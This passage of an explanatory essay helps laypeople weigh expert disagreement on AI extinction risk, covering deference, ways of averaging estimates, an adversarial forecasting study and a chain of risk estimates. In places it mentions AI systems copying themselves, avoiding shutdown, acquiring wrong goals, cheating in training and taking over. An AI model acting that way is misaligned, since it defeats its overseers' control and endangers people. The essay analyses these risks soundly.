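| The experts' arguments and their replies to each other | Books, essays and interviews from every side | A layperson cannot check many of the premises |
| Agreement from other experts | Surveys and open letters | It is hard to tell who reached a view independently |
| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | Degrees, posts and prizes | They mostly certify skill at machine learning |
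| Interests and biases | Employers, investments and donors | Both sides have them |
| Track records | Forecasts about AI progress | Nobody has a record on extinction |

A novice who can't check the experts' premises can still watch how they debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves several rebuttals unanswered, Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first knows more. He warns against confusing this advantage with quick, smooth delivery, which coaching can produce. On AI risk as a whole, the test favours neither side, because both have answered each other at length. It works better on a narrow point, where a reader can look up, for example, whether LeCun has answered the objection that language models correct their own mistakes.

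Goldman also argues that a second expert's agreement adds evidence if and only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If a junior researcher would agree with Hinton 80% of the time whether he is right or wrong, their agreement adds nothing, however clever they are. If they would agree 80% of the time when he is right and 40% when he is wrong, their agreement doubles the odds that he is right.

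As for interests, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Nobody has made a similar comparison for research on AI risk.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only a specialist can assess that prediction today, but anyone in the city will be able to check it on the day. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something the rest of us don't. People can't check a prediction of human extinction this way, so what may be the best kind of evidence is missing for the main question.

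*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes between assessing the issue and assessing the experts as ways to decide whom to believe. Goldman chose to assess the experts, since a novice is unlikely to judge their subject better than they do. On AI risk, a reader needs to do some of both, because nobody's expertise covers the whole argument and any careful reader can assess some of its steps.

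### How far to defer

Most readers already lean toward one side of this dispute, so they also have to decide how much their own view should count. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Adam Elga (2007) defends the equal-weight view, which holds that people should give the conclusion of an epistemic peer (someone as likely as they are to be right) the same weight as their own. On this view, if two equally good judges watch a close horse race and name different winners, neither should stay confident. Elga argues that rejecting the view would absurdly allow a judge to become convinced of being the better one just by counting the disagreements and assuming that the other had made most of the mistakes.

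Elga denies that his equal-weight view would require people to suspend judgement on almost every interesting question because they have intelligent friends who disagree with them. He argues that on large questions, people who disagree about the main point usually disagree about many related ones too, so they don't regard each other as peers. That reply defends the view but makes it much less useful here. Yudkowsky and LeCun disagree about language models, intelligence and what we can learn from evolution, so neither has to count the other as a peer, and the equal-weight view does not require either to adjust his views at all. Weatherson objects that the equal-weight view is itself a philosophical position on which philosophers disagree, so anyone who follows it has a reason to doubt it.

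Gregory Lewis, a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, went further than Elga in a 2017 defence of epistemic modesty. He argued that a person's own conviction should count for no more than that of one other peer. In his example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who is just as good at identifying trees, is 40% sure. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, and so should Adam, because being Adam doesn't make his judgement any better. Where real experts exist, Lewis considers a layperson's opinion far less reliable than theirs.

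The best objection to Lewis is that a modest person still has to choose which experts to defer to. In an example Lewis gives himself, specialists in explosives in the early 1940s would probably have said that no bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project were building one. Anyone choosing between these groups had to decide whether the question was about explosives or atomic nuclei, which already required thinking about the subject. AI risk presents the same choice, since conference authors, superforecasters and safety researchers give very different figures. Lewis accepts that the choice can be hard, and recommends having little confidence in any answer when the experts disagree.

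He also recommends keeping a person's own estimate from the evidence separate from the figure they reach after considering other people's views. Hinton gave both in 2024, saying that he personally thought the risk was above 50% but usually said 10 to 20% because people he respected thought it was lower. A reader who averages Hinton's lower figure with a sceptic's counts the sceptics twice. Interviewers should ask for both numbers and use the personal one when combining it with other people's.

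Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, also from 2017, argues against modesty. He wants people to ask whether anything punishes a group of experts for being wrong. The stock market is hard to beat because anyone who notices a mispriced share can profit by trading it, which corrects the price. An outsider who notices a central bank's mistake cannot correct it or profit from it in the same way, and the officials may lose little by continuing. Yudkowsky thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and that he could reasonably believe this even though its economists had far better credentials.

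Yudkowsky does defer to people whose judgement has proved better than his. He once spent about two months writing a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, against the advice of his colleague Anna Salamon, who wanted to improvise a lesson. The script failed. Although an outsider would have backed Yudkowsky because of his more impressive record, he concluded that he should avoid overruling her in similar cases. In *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, the book's last chapter, he calls both modesty and immodesty bad heuristics because people overcorrect with either one.

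The main objection is that almost anyone can tell a story about why the experts are wrong. *Book review* (2017), an online review of *Inadequate Equilibria*, says that people who claim to detect such failures should have decent evidence that they are better than average at it. Lewis thinks that even the most successful contrarians, though right more often than chance, are still wrong most of the time.

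Yudkowsky's test is useful on AI risk, though it doesn't favour him. Builders who are too relaxed about extinction and theorists who are too alarmed face no penalty for being wrong, at least until it is too late to matter. By his own standard, both groups deserve less trust on this question than engineers do on bridges. Lewis's advice is the safer starting point for a layperson, and Yudkowsky's test helps to identify the questions on which expert opinion is less reliable than usual.

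### Three estimates and two formulas

Some readers will want a single number. Suppose three experts, Ana, Ben and Carla, put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, 10% and 95%.

Averaging experts' estimates only makes sense if they are for the same event by the same date, because otherwise the average isn't the probability of any particular event. Hinton's 10% on *Newsnight* was about the next decade, while the forecasters in the 2022 tournament were asked about 2100. Some surveys count a permanent loss of human power as well as extinction.

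The arithmetic mean of the three invented estimates is 35%. The other common method uses the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 10% becomes 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. Ana's odds are about 0.001 and Carla's are 19. Multiplying all three odds gives 0.0021, and the cube root of that is 0.128. Dividing 0.128 by 1.128 converts it back to a probability of about 11%.

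| Experts admitted | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Carla | 35% | 11% |
| Ana and Ben | 5% | 1% |
| Ben and Carla | 52.5% | 59% |

With all three experts, changing the formula changes the answer by a factor of about three. Leaving Carla out cuts the geometric figure from 11% to 1%, and leaving Ana out raises it to 59%. Dismissing Carla as a crank or Ana as naive therefore affects the answer more than the choice of formula does. An editor who excludes an expert should state the reason and apply it to everyone. Carla's extreme number is a poor reason to exclude her, because Ana's is extreme too. A good reason to exclude an expert is that they are merely repeating somebody else's number.

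The arithmetic mean is defensible if a reader thinks that exactly one of the three experts has the right picture but has no idea which. Each expert then has a one-in-three chance of being right, so their estimates get equal weight. This gives high estimates a large effect on the average. Carla's estimate alone would keep it near 32%, down from 35%, even if Ana and Ben both said zero. Giving her that much influence is reasonable if she may understand something the others have missed, but not if she is simply overconfident.

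The geometric mean suits experts who have all weighed roughly the same evidence and made errors in both directions. It also handles new evidence more consistently than the arithmetic mean. If a discovery doubles every expert's odds of extinction, the geometric mean becomes 20% whether the reader combines the estimates before or after the update. The arithmetic mean becomes 52% if the reader combines them before the update and 39% if the reader combines them after.

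The weakness of the geometric mean is that very small estimates affect it heavily. If Ana said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, it would fall from 11% to 1.3%, while the arithmetic mean would stay at 35%. If a single expert said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others said. Few people can reliably tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million, so a reader should ask how seriously Ana means her estimate.

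Splitting the difference with each expert in turn can also mislead, because the result can depend on the order in which the reader meets them. Wilson raises this kind of problem for Elga's method in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*. Someone who starts with Ana's 0.1%, moves halfway to Ben's estimate and then halfway to Carla's ends up at 50%, while someone who hears Carla before Ben ends up at 29%. It is better to collect all the estimates and combine them once. Even then, neither formula corrects for experts who took their opinions from each other.

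### Weights that somebody can check

Equal weights make sense only if the reader knows nothing that distinguishes the experts. Otherwise, the reader can choose some checks before seeing any estimates and give each expert one point for each check they pass.

| Check | Ana (0.1%) | Ben (10%) | Carla (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has set out the steps behind the estimate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has a good Brier score on questions about AI | Yes | Yes | No |
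| Can explain the opposing case in a way its supporters accept | No | Yes | No |
| Has named something that could happen by 2030 and would change the estimate | Yes | No | No |
| Weight | 2 | 3 | 1 |

With these weights, the arithmetic mean is 21% and the geometric figure is 5%. If Carla names an observation that would change her mind, her weight rises to 2 and the figures become 31% and 11%. That one answer more than doubles the geometric figure, so anyone who publishes a weighted number should also publish the checks and show how the number changes when one of them does.

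No research shows that passing two of these checks makes someone twice as reliable as passing one. Stating the checks lets critics object to a particular one or point out that the reader has marked it wrongly, which they can't do if the reader says only that they "trust Ben more".

### What eight weeks of argument changed

All this assumes that the experts will go on disagreeing. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) tested whether they would still disagree if they had enough time to talk. A version appeared in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

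In the project, which ran in April and May 2023, 22 participants looked for questions with answers due by 2030. Eleven were worried about AI and 11 were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The worried participants were all such experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

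The sceptics and the worried group both estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the organisers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but arguments were not the only cause. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4.

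Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for why the groups disagreed. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not a good explanation. Disagreement about whether powerful AI is possible was not a good explanation either. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly higher than the worried group's 88%.

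Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the gap either. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics would take a real demonstration seriously, although theoretical arguments had not persuaded them, and the worried participants would relax somewhat if years passed without one.

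Most of the disagreement was about the longer run. The groups differed on how soon AI would far surpass people at everything that matters, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. But over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance of at least one severe outcome from a list that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being, compared with 40% for the worried group.

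The two groups made these forecasts from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and was more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps. For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because when someone whose reasoning you trust changes their mind, it suggests they have learned something important.

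The project was small, and the organisers deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly, so it provides little evidence about how argument affects people with moderate views. It also predates three years of progress in AI. But its result is fairly typical. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects in which opponents worked together. It found that the projects usually led to a better understanding of the problem but rarely to a clear winner. All 13 were completed, so the overall record, including abandoned projects, may be worse.

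Combining the two groups' final medians gives 10% with the arithmetic mean and 1.7% with the geometric mean of the odds, but nobody in the project believed either number. The four long-run disagreements are more informative because each points to a different kind of evidence.

### A builder's claim

For example, LeCun claimed in Seoul that gradual progress rules out a sudden takeover by a superhuman system. This claim combines a forecast about progress with a conclusion about safety. A checkable version is that weaker systems will show dangerous faults in public for several years before any system can overpower governments.

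LeCun's experience is relevant to the forecast about progress, at least over the next few years, but less relevant to whether people will act on a warning. His argument also has a gap, because gradual progress helps only if weaker systems have the same faults as stronger ones and somebody corrects those faults. The Hugging Face break-in was the kind of early warning he would expect, and OpenAI took about a week to learn of it.

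He was right early about neural networks but later underrated language models. Forecasters have generally underestimated the speed of AI progress, which is a reason to expect fewer years of warning than he does.

The most useful agreement comes from Paul Christiano, who also expects fairly smooth progress. He has spent his career trying to prevent a catastrophe, so a wish to dismiss the danger cannot explain his view, as it might a sceptic's. LeCun's company gives him a motive to stress the limits of language models, but less of a motive to say that progress will be gradual. Given all this, a reader might reasonably put the chance of several years of visible warnings at 60 to 90%. That is a good reason to expect that people will have time to correct faults, though they may not use it.

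### A theorist's claim

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the preferences of a mature AI built with anything like current techniques are vanishingly unlikely to match ours. This claim is about what training produces, so someone could accept both it and LeCun's claim, and expect slow progress toward a system with the wrong goals.

Researchers who study how training shapes behaviour are best placed to check the claim that training nearly always goes wrong, with help from biologists on the comparison with evolution. That comparison and the recorded cases of models cheating show that training can go wrong, but they do not show that it nearly always will, and neither do counting arguments.

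Yudkowsky deserves credit for seeing early that the question mattered, but his past forecasts of sudden and drastic change are a reason to discount his near-certainty. The latest AI Impacts survey partly supports him, since many researchers see a substantial risk, but their estimates also depend on many things besides a system's goals. His book and his institute's donors give him an interest in defending his view, though he held it long before the book. A reader might put the chance of seriously wrong goals at 10 to 60%. The range is wide because the evidence comes from systems much weaker than the ones in question.

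### Putting the claims back together

Each claim is about one link in the argument for extinction. Yudkowsky's claim is about what goals training produces, and LeCun's mainly affects whether developers will have time to correct a fault. The table gives invented low and high estimates for every link, each assuming that the earlier links hold.

| Link in the argument, by 2100 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
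| AI surpasses people at most cognitive work | 80% | 95% |
| Training gives such systems seriously wrong goals | 10% | 60% |
| Developers fail to correct this in time | 15% | 60% |
| The systems are able to cause human extinction | 30% | 80% |
| Companies and governments fail to stop them | 40% | 80% |
| All five together | 0.14% | 22% |

The two totals differ by a factor of about 150, although no single pair of estimates differs by more than a factor of six. Two sensible people can therefore disagree widely about the total without either holding an extreme view on any one link. The full range is probably too wide for most readers, since few people would choose the lowest or the highest figure every time. But a reader who can't narrow the estimates for each link should report a range, because a single figure such as 5% would hide how little they know.

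A range of probabilities can be enough to act on. One sceptic in the *Roots of Disagreement* project wrote that policy should be the same for a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as for a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Yudkowsky and Soares would shut down the field even if the risk were 5%. Some policy disputes are therefore less about the probability than about a measure's drawbacks and whether it would work.

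A legislator's aide can start with measures that make sense at both ends of the range, such as requiring companies to report incidents like the July break-in. That would help against ordinary cyberattacks even if the risk of extinction were zero. LeCun and Ng already want good safety standards or better testing. The case for a long halt to AI development depends much more on where in the range the truth lies, because a halt would delay any benefits to medicine and science and might fail if some countries ignored it.

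Multiplying a small probability by eight billion lives can't show whether a measure would work. If a measure removed a twentieth of the risk, it would save an expected 600,000 lives at the bottom of the range and nearly 90 million at the top, which makes almost anything look worthwhile. But the twentieth is an assumption, and a badly designed measure could remove none of the risk or add to it. Before supporting a costly measure, the aide should ask for evidence that it would work, both from AI researchers and from people who have run inspections or negotiated arms treaties.
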